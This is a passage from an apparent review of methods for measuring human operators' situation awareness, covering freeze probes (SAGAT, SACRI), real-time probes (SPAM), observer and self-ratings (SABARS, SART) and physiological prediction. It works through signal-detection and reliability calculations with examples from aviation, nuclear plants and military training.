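Endsley's remedy is to draw the probes at random from everything the operator needs to know, including items that seem unimportant at that moment. If the researcher asked only about the most important things, the questions would reveal what these were. A participant who might face any of 26 probes also has little to gain from focusing on one of them. Many researchers, however, use a short list of probes to save time and lose most of this protection.

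The performance experiments leave open whether the probes change what pilots attend to. Kills and losses are crude measures, and a pilot could shift his attention considerably without affecting either. The pilots in Endsley's first two experiments had also completed 18 practice trials with SAGAT before the real ones. If the probes had already changed their habits, the change would have affected battles with and without freezes, so comparing the two would not have revealed it. A better check would be to compare participants' answers to a probe the first time they meet it with their later answers to the same probe, against a group that practised the task for just as long without any probes.

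### Knowing where to look

The last objection is that an operator may be well informed without remembering a particular value. The controller's display shows the speed of every aircraft, so she may use her limited working memory for something else instead of memorising them. When the screen goes blank, she gets the speed probe wrong, although she could have found the answer in a second while the display was on. Francis Durso and his colleagues therefore developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the displays on and times the answers.

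The strength of this objection depends on the item. A controller can look up a speed when she knows she needs it, but nothing prompts her to look for a conflict she does not know exists. The objection is therefore strong for many Level 1 probes and fairly weak for Levels 2 and 3, unless the display itself shows the conflict and the time remaining. Its strength also depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the question is whether the controller would notice that a recommended turn leads into a storm, what she has in mind when the recommendation arrives matters, because she may accept it without checking anything.

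Researchers can also write probes that require less exact knowledge. They can ask which of two aircraft is faster, rather than asking for the speed in knots, or ask whether a reading is rising or falling. Operators are more likely to keep this information in mind, and it is often what they need for the decision.

### SACRI and the two kinds of error

The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI) adapts SAGAT for nuclear power plants. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø, of the Norwegian institute that developed it, describe it in the volume by Garland and Endsley. SACRI covers 35 measurements of the plant's state, such as the water level in the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Operators may have to say how each measurement has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will change over the next few minutes. At each freeze, a computer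 picks 12 of the resulting 105 questions. Operators choose from answers like "increase", "same" and "decrease".

The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's log and sort them into four groups. Reporting a significant drift that is happening is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a significant drift when there is none is a false alarm, and reporting none when there is none is a correct rejection.

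A percentage of correct answers mixes up what a person knows with how readily she says yes. An operator who reports that every measurement is drifting will catch every real drift, and she will score high if most of the measurements are drifting. Signal detection theory separates the two. Wixted (2026) explains in *Signal Detection Theory* that accuracy depends both on how well the evidence distinguishes two states of the world and on how cautiously the person decides between them.

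The usual calculation starts from the hit rate H, which is the share of real drifts that the operator reports, and the false alarm rate F, the share of steady measurements that she reports as drifting. Sensitivity, or how well she tells the two apart, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and bias, or how far she leans towards one answer, is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve that has that proportion of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means that the operator can't tell drifting measurements from steady ones. She leans towards reporting drift if c is negative and against it if c is positive.

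Suppose she reports 80% of the real drifts and wrongly reports 30% of the steady measurements. Then z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.3) is about −0.52, so

d′ = 0.84 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.37 (from unrounded values)

c = −(0.84 − 0.52) / 2 ≈ −0.16.

She distinguishes the two fairly well and leans slightly towards reporting drift. A more cautious colleague reports only 50% of the real drifts and about 9% of the steady measurements. His d′ is also about 1.37, but his c is 0.68. If half the measurements are drifting, she gets 75% right and he gets 71%. If 80% are drifting, she gets 78% right and he gets only 58%. They distinguish drifting from steady measurements about equally well, but he needs more evidence before he reports a drift, so the percentages make him seem to know much less about the plant. He may need a different threshold for reporting drift rather than a better display.

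SACRI uses a related measure of sensitivity, A′, which does not assume normal curves. When H is at least as large as F,

A′ = 1/2 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)].

A′ is 0.5 for someone who can't tell the two apart and 1 for someone who makes no errors. The operator in the example scores about 0.83. The four groups have no obvious place for an operator who reports a rise when the level is falling. She has correctly noticed a drift but badly misunderstands the plant's state.

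Collier and Follesø report four small studies. A licensed crew from the Loviisa plant in Finland scored significantly higher than unlicensed test participants in Norway, and among six research staff, A′ fell just after something went wrong in the simulated plant. Both results are expected if SACRI measures SA. The researchers also sometimes stopped updating a list of alarms. More surprisingly, the three best-qualified staff averaged 0.81 while the list was out of date and 0.62 after it started updating again. Collier and Follesø suggest that the live list may have given them too much to take in. But stopping a live list made no difference to the same three people's scores, so the first result may well be due to chance.

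They also found no significant correlations between scores for the past, the present and the future, and took this as evidence that SACRI measures separate components of SA. This would fit the doubts about treating SA as a single quantity. But with so few data points, a correlation had to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the analysis could have missed moderate relationships.

### QUASA and confidence

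Barry McGuinness of the defence company BAE Systems applied the same theory to military command posts. *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* (McGuinness, 2004) combines true/false probes with self-ratings. An officer reads a statement about the situation, such as "The enemy has crossed the river", marks it true or false, and rates her confidence from very low to very high. She answers while the task continues, so QUASA does not need a freeze, but the scoring would work just as well with one.

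A hit now means that the officer accepts a true statement, and a false alarm means that she accepts a false one. The formulas for d′ and c stay the same, and a negative c means that she is inclined to believe what she reads. An officer who accepts 80% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones has a d′ of 1.37, the same as the plant operator's.

A score for one person is imprecise unless she answers many probes. With 20 true and 20 false statements, the standard error of that d′ would be about 0.43, so the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.5 to 2.2. If she accepted all the true statements, z(H) would be infinite. Researchers usually prevent this by adding a small correction to the counts before calculating the rates, but with few probes the size of the correction can noticeably change the result.

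Scores also depend on how the researcher writes the false statements. If the enemy is on the west bank of a river, a claim that they are 100 miles away is easier to reject than a claim that they are on the east bank. An officer with the same knowledge could therefore have a d′ of 2.5 in one study and 1 in another. Comparing two displays is fair only if both groups see the same statements or equally difficult ones.

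The confidence ratings show whether the officer knows which of her answers might be wrong. Two officers might both get 75% right, but one is very confident in every answer and the other only in those she gets right. The second officer knows when to check the map again, while the first is more likely to act on her mistakes. Salmon and colleagues count this comparison between actual and perceived SA as an advantage of QUASA, though they found little evidence that QUASA had been used or validated. A rating of "high" might mean 70% sure to one officer and 95% to another, so the researcher would have to ask for percentages to tell whether either is overconfident.

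## Probes given while the task runs

The operator answers real-time probes while she works, so the researcher doesn't have to stop the task or hide the displays. The most closely studied method is SPAM, which Durso and his colleagues developed as an alternative to freeze probes.

### How SPAM works

The researcher first signals that a question is waiting, often by ringing the landline that a controller uses to talk to colleagues. She picks up when she is ready, hears the question and answers it with her displays in view. This gives the researcher three numbers:

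- The time from the signal to her acceptance. Researchers take this as a measure of workload, because a busy controller will leave the phone ringing.
- The time from the question to her answer. Researchers take this as a measure of SA.
- Whether the answer is correct.

The answer time matters most. People get most questions right when they can look at the display, so accuracy often differs little between them.

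SPAM is based on the theory that SA includes knowing where to find information. According to Strybel, Vu and colleagues, in *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing*, an operator with good SA remembers either a fact or where to find it. She answers fastest if she remembers the fact, but knowing where to look is still faster than searching. SPAM questions usually ask for comparisons, such as which of two aircraft is higher, because controllers are thought to picture traffic that way.

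Under SPAM, a controller therefore gets nearly full credit for a speed she can look up in a second, while a freeze probe would give her none. SPAM works less well for a conflict she has not noticed. A question about whether two named aircraft will conflict draws her attention to them, and she may work out the right answer in a few seconds. Her longer response time is then the only sign that she didn't already know.

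Some evidence suggests that people look up details on the display instead of memorizing them. When researchers tracked participants' eyes during real-time probes, participants looked at the radar more often for specific or low-priority questions than for general or high-priority ones.

### What a faster answer means

A researcher might ask two controllers whether the eastbound and northbound aircraft will conflict. Both correctly say yes, but controller A takes 2 seconds and controller B takes 6. According to SPAM theory, A has better SA because she had already seen the conflict or knew exactly where to look. The difference in response time could also have several other explanations.

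A may just be quicker at reading or listening to questions and answering them. The researcher can check this by asking both controllers easy questions that have nothing to do with the traffic. If A takes 1 second over these and B takes 3, subtracting those times from their original 2 and 6 seconds leaves 1 second for A and 3 for B, so the gap shrinks from 4 seconds to 2. It also matters when the clock starts. Strybel and colleagues showed pilots questions on a screen and started the clock when each question appeared, so slow readers would have seemed to have worse SA.

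General mental ability might also explain both fast answers and good performance. *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?* (2006) examined whether SA improves predictions of performance on a simulation from the US Federal Aviation Administration's controller selection tests. Strybel and colleagues report that SPAM times predicted novice controllers' performance after researchers accounted for cognitive skills. This makes it less likely that SPAM only identifies people who are generally quick.

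A may also be trading accuracy for speed. Suppose that over 40 yes-or-no questions A gets 70% right and B gets 95%. If each guesses whenever she doesn't know, A knew the answer to only 16 questions and guessed the other 24, getting 12 of them right. B knew 36. Averaging the times of correct answers only, as researchers often do, doesn't solve the problem, because 12 of A's 28 correct answers were quick guesses. The researcher has to look at speed and accuracy together, over many questions.

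Finally, A may have been asked at an easier moment, with four aircraft on her screen while B had fifteen. Waiting until the controller is ready should help, but the traffic keeps moving after she accepts, and B may have had to give a pilot an instruction before she could answer. Jones and Endsley (2004), in *Use of Real-Time Probes for Measuring Situation Awareness*, found that real-time probe scores correlated with workload and, weakly, with answers to freeze probes, so answer times probably partly reflect workload too. The researcher can reduce the problem by asking both controllers at the same point in the same scenario, although their earlier decisions may already have made the traffic different.

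### A test with air traffic controllers

In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic Controllers*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tried SPAM on twelve air traffic control instructors, who averaged almost 19 years in the job. Each controlled simulated traffic for 30 minutes while the researchers phoned with six questions. Three were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and three were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would get in each other's way. Each question had two possible answers.

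The instructors took almost 10 seconds to pick up the phone and another 4 seconds to answer the question. Their answers were quite accurate, especially about the present, and they took about as long to answer questions about the future as questions about the present.

The researchers compared these results with an expert's rating of each instructor's performance and with the number of actions still needed at the end to get every flight out of the sector. Fewer remaining actions meant more efficient control. Instructors who answered more questions about the present correctly got better ratings from the expert. This score and the instructors' own ratings of mental demand together accounted for 53% of the variation in the expert's ratings. Instructors who took longer to answer questions about the future tended to have more actions remaining, but response time accounted for only about 13% of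 the variation in that number.

Both results are fragile. Each instructor answered only three questions about the present, and most answers were right, so the differences between instructors must have come from one or two answers. The link between answer times and unfinished actions is weaker still (p < 0.14). The researchers included a score in their statistical model if its p-value was below 0.15, and they had five SPAM scores to try. If the five scores were independent and all unrelated to performance, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one meeting that threshold.

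The experiment also raises doubts about whether the time to accept measures only workload. The instructors had earlier worked with a teammate on a different scenario with planted errors, such as a pilot repeating an instruction wrongly. Those who caught more of the errors were slower to pick up the phone in the SPAM scenario (p < 0.03). Durso and colleagues suggest that these instructors were reluctant to take their attention off the traffic. If so, a slow pick-up may partly reflect good working habits, and a researcher who interpreted it purely as workload could mistake careful controllers for overloaded ones.

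Strybel and colleagues found better support for the usual interpretation. In their simulated approaches to Dallas-Fort Worth airport, pilots took longer to accept questions on runs they rated as more demanding. The correlation was 0.32, so workload ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in acceptance times. The runs came from only 13 pilots, with four SPAM runs each, so even this result is less certain than the p-value of 0.02 suggests.

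### Answering is a second task

A controller working out whether two aircraft will conflict isn't watching the others. Pierce, Strybel and Vu (2008) found in *Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques in a Low Fidelity Air Traffic Control Simulation* that performance on a simple control task fell when they asked questions during it.

The pilots in the Dallas-Fort Worth study had to adjust their speed to stay a set distance behind another aircraft. Their speed varied more on runs with SPAM than on runs with freezes (p = 0.03), which the researchers took as a sign of interference. But the study had no runs without questions, so the freezes may also have helped by giving pilots time to think.

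*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) did include a control group without questions. In the experiment, 50 psychology students with no experience of air traffic control each managed simulated traffic for 16 minutes. Every two minutes, everyone outside the control group received a call with three questions. Some groups got questions about only one of perception, comprehension or projection, and another got a mixture. The control group let the fewest aircraft come too close together, and the group with projection questions let the most. Participants also took longer to answer the third question in each call than the first and got it right less often, as one would expect if the call itself was a strain.

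The participants were beginners who already found the basic task hard, and the calls came at predictable times. Experienced controllers take calls every day while they work, so the calls would probably disrupt them less. Even so, Endsley's advice to include some trials without questions applies here too.

### Postponed questions

Letting operators choose when to answer reduces the interference, but the researcher then collects fewer answers from the hardest moments, when operators are most likely both to leave the phone ringing and to have lost track of something.

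Postponing questions can even reverse a comparison between two displays. Suppose a controller gets 20 questions with each display, ten at quiet moments and ten at busy ones. The new display makes busy moments harder, so she knows less during them and also postpones more questions until it is quiet. She may then score higher with the new display because she answers more of the questions at quiet moments.

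| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when she answers at a quiet moment | 90% | 90% |
| Correct when she answers at a busy moment | 50% | 40% |
| Busy-moment questions she postpones | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Score if she had to answer every question at once | 70% | 65% |
| Score with postponement | 82% | 85% |

The new display is worse but gets the higher score. The controller's acceptance time would also rise with it, and the researcher ought to notice the problem from that, unless he analyses accuracy and acceptance time separately.

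Skipped questions cause a similar problem. If the controller with the old display skipped those six questions, she would get about 11 of the remaining 14 right, or 79%. The researcher can at least calculate that her score on all 20 questions would have been between 55%, if she had got all six wrong, and 85%, if she had got them all right. That range is too wide to show which display is better.

A delay can also make the question out of date, because the controller may have turned one of the aircraft and removed the conflict before she picks up. She may also scan her screen during the delay, knowing that a question is coming, and then answer faster than she could have when the phone first rang. Researchers should therefore record the traffic both when the phone rings and when she picks up, and score her answer against the situation at the time she gives it. They could also limit how long a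 question can wait, and report how many questions exceeded that limit at busy and quiet moments.

### Questions that direct attention

A question can also draw the operator's attention to what it asks about. If a researcher asks whether two particular aircraft will conflict, a controller who has forgotten about them will check, see the problem and turn one away. Her answer is correct and she avoids the conflict, but she might not have noticed it without the question.

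The evidence so far suggests that this effect is small. Bacon and Strybel tested it with student controllers by varying what the questions were about and then introducing unusual events. According to *Online Tools of Situation Awareness*, a summary from California State University, Long Beach, the type of question did not change how quickly the students noticed these events or how often aircraft lost separation because of them.

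The 2026 experiment supports the same conclusion. The group that got projection questions, which ask about the future, had the most conflicts. If those questions had taught students to look ahead, that group should have had fewer. In a second scenario, every group got the mixed questions, and the number of conflicts did not differ significantly between groups. The students who had started with projection questions still took longer to answer, so they may have kept a habit of checking carefully.

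Neither experiment rules out the possibility that a question briefly changes how controllers handle the aircraft it mentions. To test for this, a researcher could plan questions about several pairs of aircraft, ask about a random half of the pairs, and see whether controllers deal with those sooner than the rest. Until someone runs such a test, it seems wise to avoid asking about a conflict or fault if the experiment is meant to measure whether people notice it.

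### Questions from colleagues

Operators already answer questions as part of their work, so researchers can try to make probes sound like routine questions. They can call a controller over the landline, or have a copilot who is secretly working with them question the pilot. This is particularly useful in exercises that researchers cannot stop.

Durso and colleagues partly disguised their probes by telling their instructors that all calls would come through a single landline and that only some would contain research questions. This meant nobody could ignore the phone on the assumption that it was just the experiment. A phone call also shows when someone is ready for a question, because she has to pick up first. When a copilot simply asks a question, the pilot can't first signal that he is ready, so the answer time includes however long he needs to finish what he was doing and again reflects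 workload as well as SA.

To disguise a probe fully, the researcher would have to ask something that a colleague might really want to know. The controller of the next sector could ask, "What altitude will the northbound be at when it reaches me?" This question tests projection, and the researcher can later check the answer against the radar recording. But the controller may reply that she is about to have the aircraft climb. That answer describes a plan, so the researcher has to check it against what she intended. Some questions are also hard to disguise. A colleague who asks whether two aircraft will conflict will sound as if he is warning her.

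How well probes work also depends on the setting. In simulated medical emergencies, asking questions by telephone tended to interrupt the scenario. Asking in person avoided this, but participants had trouble telling the questions apart from the rest of the conversation, and a doctor who doesn't realise she has been asked a question may stay silent even if her SA is good. Putting the questions on a handheld device produced usable answers without disrupting the scenario, though the questions were not disguised as ordinary conversation.

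## Observer ratings, self-ratings and bodily signals

Probes take up an operator's time even when the task keeps running. In army field training this can rule them out, because trainers don't want to halt a platoon's attack to question its leader. Researchers in such settings mostly rely on expert observers or on the operator's own opinion of her SA. Others try to estimate SA from eye movements, brain activity and other signals the body produces without prompting.

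### Ratings by expert observers

An observer could simply give an operator's SA a mark out of five, but two observers may disagree about what deserves a 4. A behaviourally anchored rating scale reduces this problem by describing what the observer would see at particular points. For an air traffic controller handling crossing traffic, the scale might include these descriptions:

- 1: does nothing about the conflict until an alarm sounds
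- 3: turns one aircraft in time, but has to turn it sharply
- 5: adjusts one aircraft's course early, then checks that the gap is growing

Phillips, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Happy Hour*, recommend such scales for complex military decisions because they give observers structured criteria.

The best-known scale of this kind for SA is the Situation Awareness Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale (SABARS), which Strater, Endsley and colleagues (2001) describe in *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises*. They worked with infantry experts to identify what a platoon leader needs to know in urban combat, and used this to choose 28 behaviours for observers to rate. According to Salmon and colleagues, the scale has five points from "very poor" to "very good", plus a "not applicable" option. These labels don't describe what "very good" looks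 like for each behaviour, so observers have to decide for themselves.

In the experiment, observers watched officers lead a platoon through four simulated missions. Experienced officers got better ratings than less experienced ones for gathering information, following procedures and focusing on the big picture. They also did better on freeze probes in the same missions, locating both friendly and enemy forces more accurately on a map. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, though the sample was small. Experienced officers may also simply look more competent, which could raise their ratings on every item.

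### Whether observers agree

In the volume by Garland and Endsley, Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag of the US Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory report a much larger study, of 238 F-15 pilots in 11 squadrons. Supervisors rated each pilot on 31 items, ranging from discipline and spatial ability to skill with the radar. The six-point scale ran from "acceptable" to "outstanding", because all the pilots were qualified for combat missions. The pilots rated themselves on the same items, and rated one another on SA and general fighter pilot ability.

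Researchers check agreement by having several people rate each pilot independently. They then estimate reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between pilots. A single supervisor's ratings had an average reliability of 0.50, so about half the variation came from disagreement between raters.

Averaging several raters helps because their errors partly cancel. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k similar raters has reliability

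kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

If a single supervisor's ratings have a reliability of r = 0.50, the pooled ratings of seven supervisors would have a reliability of about 0.88, the figure Bell and Waag report. A single fellow pilot had a reliability of 0.60 and the pooled group reached 0.97, which would take about 22 raters, more than most experiments can recruit.

Matthews and Beal (2002), in *Assessing Situation Awareness in Field Training Exercises*, tried SABARS on 16 cadets leading platoons and squads at the US Military Academy. Six of the ten observers rated two cadets each and four rated one, so each cadet had only one observer. The researchers therefore could not check agreement between observers, and a low rating could mean either that the cadet had poor SA or that the observer was strict.

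A high correlation between observers doesn't solve this. If one observer gives three cadets 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ratings correlate perfectly even though the observers never agree. The one-point difference does no harm when both observers rate everyone, but it makes comparisons unfair when they rate different people.

### What observers agree about

When raters agree, they may be judging something other than SA. In Bell and Waag's study, the average SA rating a pilot received from the rest of his squadron correlated 0.98 with his average rating for general ability. Supervisors' ratings on 31 items were also so consistent across items (Cronbach's alpha of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum) that each supervisor may have been recording one overall impression. The squadrons agreed on who their good pilots were, but the ratings do little to separate a pilot's awareness from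 the rest of his skill. Bell and Waag acknowledge this problem; the Air Force definition of SA they used included the ability to carry out tasks.

To test whether the ratings predicted anything, they chose 40 flight leaders with a wide range of scores and had them fly simulated air battles for a week, with four engagements in each of nine sorties. In a typical battle, two F-15s defended an airfield against two bombers and two escorting fighters, which started 80 nautical miles away. At 35 miles the escorts manoeuvred and dived, and at 15 miles the bombers turned hard and dived, so that the F-15s would briefly lose them on radar. Two retired fighter pilots, who did not know the squadron scores, watched each engagement and filled in separate checklists. After each session they discussed the engagements and agreed on a rating.

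The squadron scores correlated at 0.56 with these ratings, accounting for about 31% of the variation. With 40 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.30 to 0.74. A pilot's reputation evidently predicted how he flew in front of strangers. But the retired pilots were rating behaviours based on the squadron items, so the correlation can't show that awareness, rather than general skill, was responsible.

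Observers see what a person does and have to infer what she knows. If an air traffic controller leaves two converging aircraft alone for a minute, she may have missed the conflict, or she may know that one of them is about to descend. An expert can infer some of this from what she says on the radio and where she looks, but a quiet and efficient controller gives few clues. Salmon and colleagues question how accurately observers can rate another person's awareness, and add that being watched may change how people behave. Observers can more reliably rate whether the controller checked the weather before approving a turn than whether she understood it.

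### Staged events

A researcher can make behaviour easier to interpret by staging an event that calls for a particular action from anyone who is aware of it. Amy Pritchett, John Hansman and Eric Johnson of MIT call this action a testable response in their chapter for Garland and Endsley. In their main example, an experiment by Midkiff and Hansman, airline crews flew a simulator and could overhear controllers talking to other aircraft. The crews met nine staged situations on a three-leg flight. In one, the radio conversation suggested that another aircraft was still on the runway where they were about to land. A crew that understood this was supposed to abandon the landing.

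The crews often took milder action, such as asking the controller or each other whether the runway was clear. In another situation, the controller failed to turn the crew towards the runway, although they heard him turn the aircraft ahead of them and the one behind. Their behaviour suggested they had noticed, but they took no strong action because they were reluctant to assume a controller had made a mistake. A researcher who counted only decisive action would have concluded that they were unaware.

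A hypothetical example shows how large this error could be. Suppose 100 crews approach the occupied runway and 60 of them know about the other aircraft. Of those 60, 42 go around and 18 wait for confirmation. Of the 40 that don't know, 2 go around for some other reason. The researcher sees 44 crews go around and estimates awareness at 44%, when it is really 60%. Of the 56 crews he classes as unaware, 18, or almost a third, knew about the aircraft.

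Pritchett and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record weak reactions as well as the expected one. They see this as an advantage over probes, which might show that a crew knew about the aircraft but not that it would hesitate to act. The advantage holds if the question is whether a new cockpit display will prevent collisions. If it won't, the designer needs to know whether the crews missed the information or distrusted it. Asking about the runway beforehand would give the event away, but researchers could freeze the simulator for a random half of the crews just when they ought to act, and ask them then. They could then compare the share of those crews who know about the aircraft with the share of the other half who go around.

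Experiments on advice have the same problem. If a controller accepts a recommended turn into a thunderstorm, she may not know about the storm, or she may know and assume that the software has allowed for it. The researcher can't tell from her acceptance alone whether to give her a better weather display or correct her beliefs about the software.

Staged events also have to be believable and repeatable. A pilot who meets a near-collision every ten minutes will start to expect them, and one who flies more slowly than planned may never meet the other aircraft. The MIT group wrote software that adjusts the paths of the simulated aircraft to the participant's position. In their tests, the planned situations still occurred when participants changed speed or missed a turn, unless they flew their aircraft at the extremes of its performance.

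A single event also covers only one piece of knowledge. Michael Vidulich, another contributor to Garland and Endsley's volume, proposed a Global Implicit Measure to cover more. At every frame of a simulated air battle, software would score 1 or 0 for each thing the rules of engagement required of the pilot, such as having the correct target selected. The average would be the pilot's SA score. Vidulich expected this much data to give the measure statistical power. But at 30 frames a second, a pilot who keeps one target selected for a minute produces 1,800 scores from what may be a single decision. The measure would also give the same score to a pilot who selects the right target out of habit and one who knows why it is right.

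### The Situation Awareness Rating Technique

Self-ratings are much cheaper, since they need only a short questionnaire after the task. The most widely used is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor published in 1990. He had aircrew describe flying situations that involved SA and drew ten items from the distinctions they made. The operator rates each item from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Taylor sorts the items into three groups in his chapter for Garland and Endsley:

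| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Demand on attention (D) | complexity, variability and instability of the situation |
| Supply of attention (S) | arousal, concentration, division of attention, spare mental capacity |
| Understanding (U) | quantity of information, quality of information, familiarity |

The overall score is

SA = U − (D − S).

Taylor reasons that SA depends mostly on understanding, and that attention keeps this understanding up to date. The formula therefore lowers an operator's score when the demand on her attention exceeds the supply, because she can't keep up, and raises it when she has attention to spare.

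Suppose a controller's ratings add up to U = 15, D = 12 and S = 20. Her score is 15 − (12 − 20) = 23, on a scale that runs from −14 to 46. The next day the traffic feels simpler and steadier, so D falls to 8, and her score rises to 27 although her understanding is the same. The formula can even reward automation that leaves her knowing less:

| | U | D | S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 15 | 12 | 20 | 23 |
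| Task feels easier | 15 | 8 | 20 | 27 |
| Software takes over conflict detection and she understands less | 12 | 6 | 20 | 26 |

In the last row she is out of the loop, yet her score is higher than when she did the work herself. Taylor recognised part of the problem and wrote that the formula might need revision for very undemanding tasks, where boredom and complacency could reduce SA.

Researchers need to report whether they added or averaged the ratings in each group, because the choice can change which controller scores higher. Taylor describes combining the averages, while the example adds the ratings. Adding gives supply extra weight because it has four items and the other groups have three. The first controller scores 23 by addition and 5 − (4 − 5) = 6 by averages. A colleague with U = 19, D = 12 and S = 15 scores lower by addition, at 22, but higher by averages, at about 6.1.

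Endsley objected to including workload in a measure of SA. Taylor replied that the concept came from aircrew, who regarded managing their attention as part of it, and that a researcher who defines SA narrowly and then accepts only evidence that fits the definition is reasoning in a circle. He also reported that SART scores had accounted for about 30 to 40% of the variation in performance. But this can't settle the dispute, because workload and familiarity should predict performance whether or not they belong to SA. Reporting the three groups of SART ratings separately is safer, because readers can then see whether a new display improved understanding or only made the task feel easier.

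Even the understanding items do not measure whether operators understood the information correctly, because an operator can rate it as plentiful, good and familiar and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Why self-ratings and objective measures diverge

People can't report gaps in their SA that they don't know about. Vidulich gives the example of a pilot who rates his SA as high just before an enemy he never saw shoots him down. If he survives and rates his SA afterwards, being shot down may influence his rating. Matthews and Beal warn that soldiers' opinions of their SA may depend on how well they think they or their unit performed, and Salmon and colleagues add that people may forget the periods when their SA was poor.

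Endsley (2020) compared objective and subjective measures of SA in *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, a meta-analysis of studies that had used both. She concluded that people's beliefs about their own SA are often a poor guide to how much they know. A high SART score is therefore weak evidence that an operator would answer probes correctly.

In the platoon experiment by Strater and colleagues, participants also answered three general questions about their workload, performance and awareness. Their answers did not distinguish experienced officers from inexperienced ones, although SABARS and the freeze probes did. Inexperienced officers may have judged themselves by a lower standard, or may not have realised how much an experienced officer would have noticed. In Bell and Waag's study, pilots' self-ratings correlated only 0.45 with supervisors' ratings, while the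 ratings by supervisors and fellow pilots correlated 0.91.

Self-ratings and observer ratings also disagreed in the cadet exercise. Matthews and Beal gave the cadets the Mission Awareness Rating Scale, which has four questions about how well they could identify, understand, predict and decide, and four about the mental effort this took. Platoon leaders rated themselves higher than squad leaders did, but the observers' SABARS ratings did not differ between the groups. The platoon leaders had a broader view of the mission and may have known more, or they may have been more confident. The study had eight cadets in each group and no probes, so it can't show which explanation is right. The scale keeps effort separate from awareness, which SART's overall score does not.

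Repeated ratings are also hard to interpret, because a change may be real. In the volume by Garland and Endsley, Gary Reid, who worked on workload measures for the Air Force, describes a volunteer who did the same laboratory task on a Friday and the following Monday. The volunteer rated it as much more demanding on Monday, after spending the weekend ill in bed. He may have accurately reported how hard the task had become for him. On SART, the extra demand would have lowered his SA score even if he understood the task just as well.

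Self-ratings are still useful as measures of confidence. Researchers can compare them with probe scores, as they do with the confidence ratings in QUASA, to see which operators are likely to act on a mistake without checking.

### Eye movements and brain activity

Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long. If an air traffic controller never looks at the weather display, she probably hasn't seen the storm, unless a colleague told her about it. If she does look at the display, it is less safe to conclude that she has seen the storm, because people sometimes look straight at something without taking it in, which Salmon and colleagues call the "look but do not see" phenomenon. Comprehension and projection are even harder to infer from eye movements. A controller may look back and forth between two aircraft because she has recognised a conflict or because she is confused about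 them.

Other sensors measure situation awareness less directly. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to track blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Researchers also record heartbeat, breathing and the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with sweating. No known pattern in these signals shows that a person is aware of something specific, such as a storm.

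Researchers therefore record the signals while people do a task, measure SA in the usual way, often with freeze probes, and train a statistical model to find the combination of signals that best predicts the SA scores. The model can then estimate SA from the signals alone, without interrupting the task.

Such a model inherits the errors of the scores it was trained on. If freeze probes penalise controllers for not memorising speeds they could look up, the model will learn to associate those controllers' signals with poor SA. Random errors also limit how well the model can predict scores. If half the variation in probe scores comes from lucky guesses and from which questions happened to come up, even a perfect estimate of what people knew could account for only the other half. A model may also pick up tiredness or workload, and would then be wrong about a tired operator who was well informed.

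Zhang and colleagues systematically reviewed the evidence linking bodily signals to SA in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, cite this review as showing that many kinds of sensor are potentially useful, and point out that earlier predictive models had used only one or two sensors at a time. Many of those models only classified SA as high or low. Some covered awareness of a single hazard, and others used tasks much simpler than real work.

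### Predicting probe scores with six sensors

Smith and colleagues tried to predict all three levels of SA on a continuous scale. They recorded EEG, fNIRS, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance from 31 people aged 20 to 38, seven of whom had flown an aircraft. The participants worked for 24 minutes on a simulation developed by NASA. They had to watch dials and warning lights, take over when an autopilot failed, change radio frequencies and keep fuel tanks at the right level.

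The simulation froze 12 times, at intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. Each time, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level, drawn from a bank of 91. On average they got 4.87 out of 6 right at each level, where guessing would give 3. Six questions give an imprecise score, because someone with an 81% chance of answering each one correctly will typically score about one question above or below their average by chance. The researchers adjusted the scores for difficulty and averaged each one with the scores before and after it. After dropping the first and last freezes, they had 300 observations.

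They trained the models on 80% of these observations at a time and tested them on the rest. Their measure of accuracy was

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean).

A perfect model has a Q² of 1. A model that always predicts the average score gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
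| One model using all the signals | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| A model for each of the six sensors, with predictions combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

A Q² of 0.41 means the typical error (root mean square) was about 23% smaller than if the researchers had predicted the average for everyone. Smith and colleagues say this may not yet be accurate enough to control automation in real time. The figure of 0.48 is probably a little too high, because they chose those two sensors after seeing how well each had performed on the same data. EEG would also be awkward outside the laboratory, since the electrodes take a long time to fit and movement disturbs the signal.

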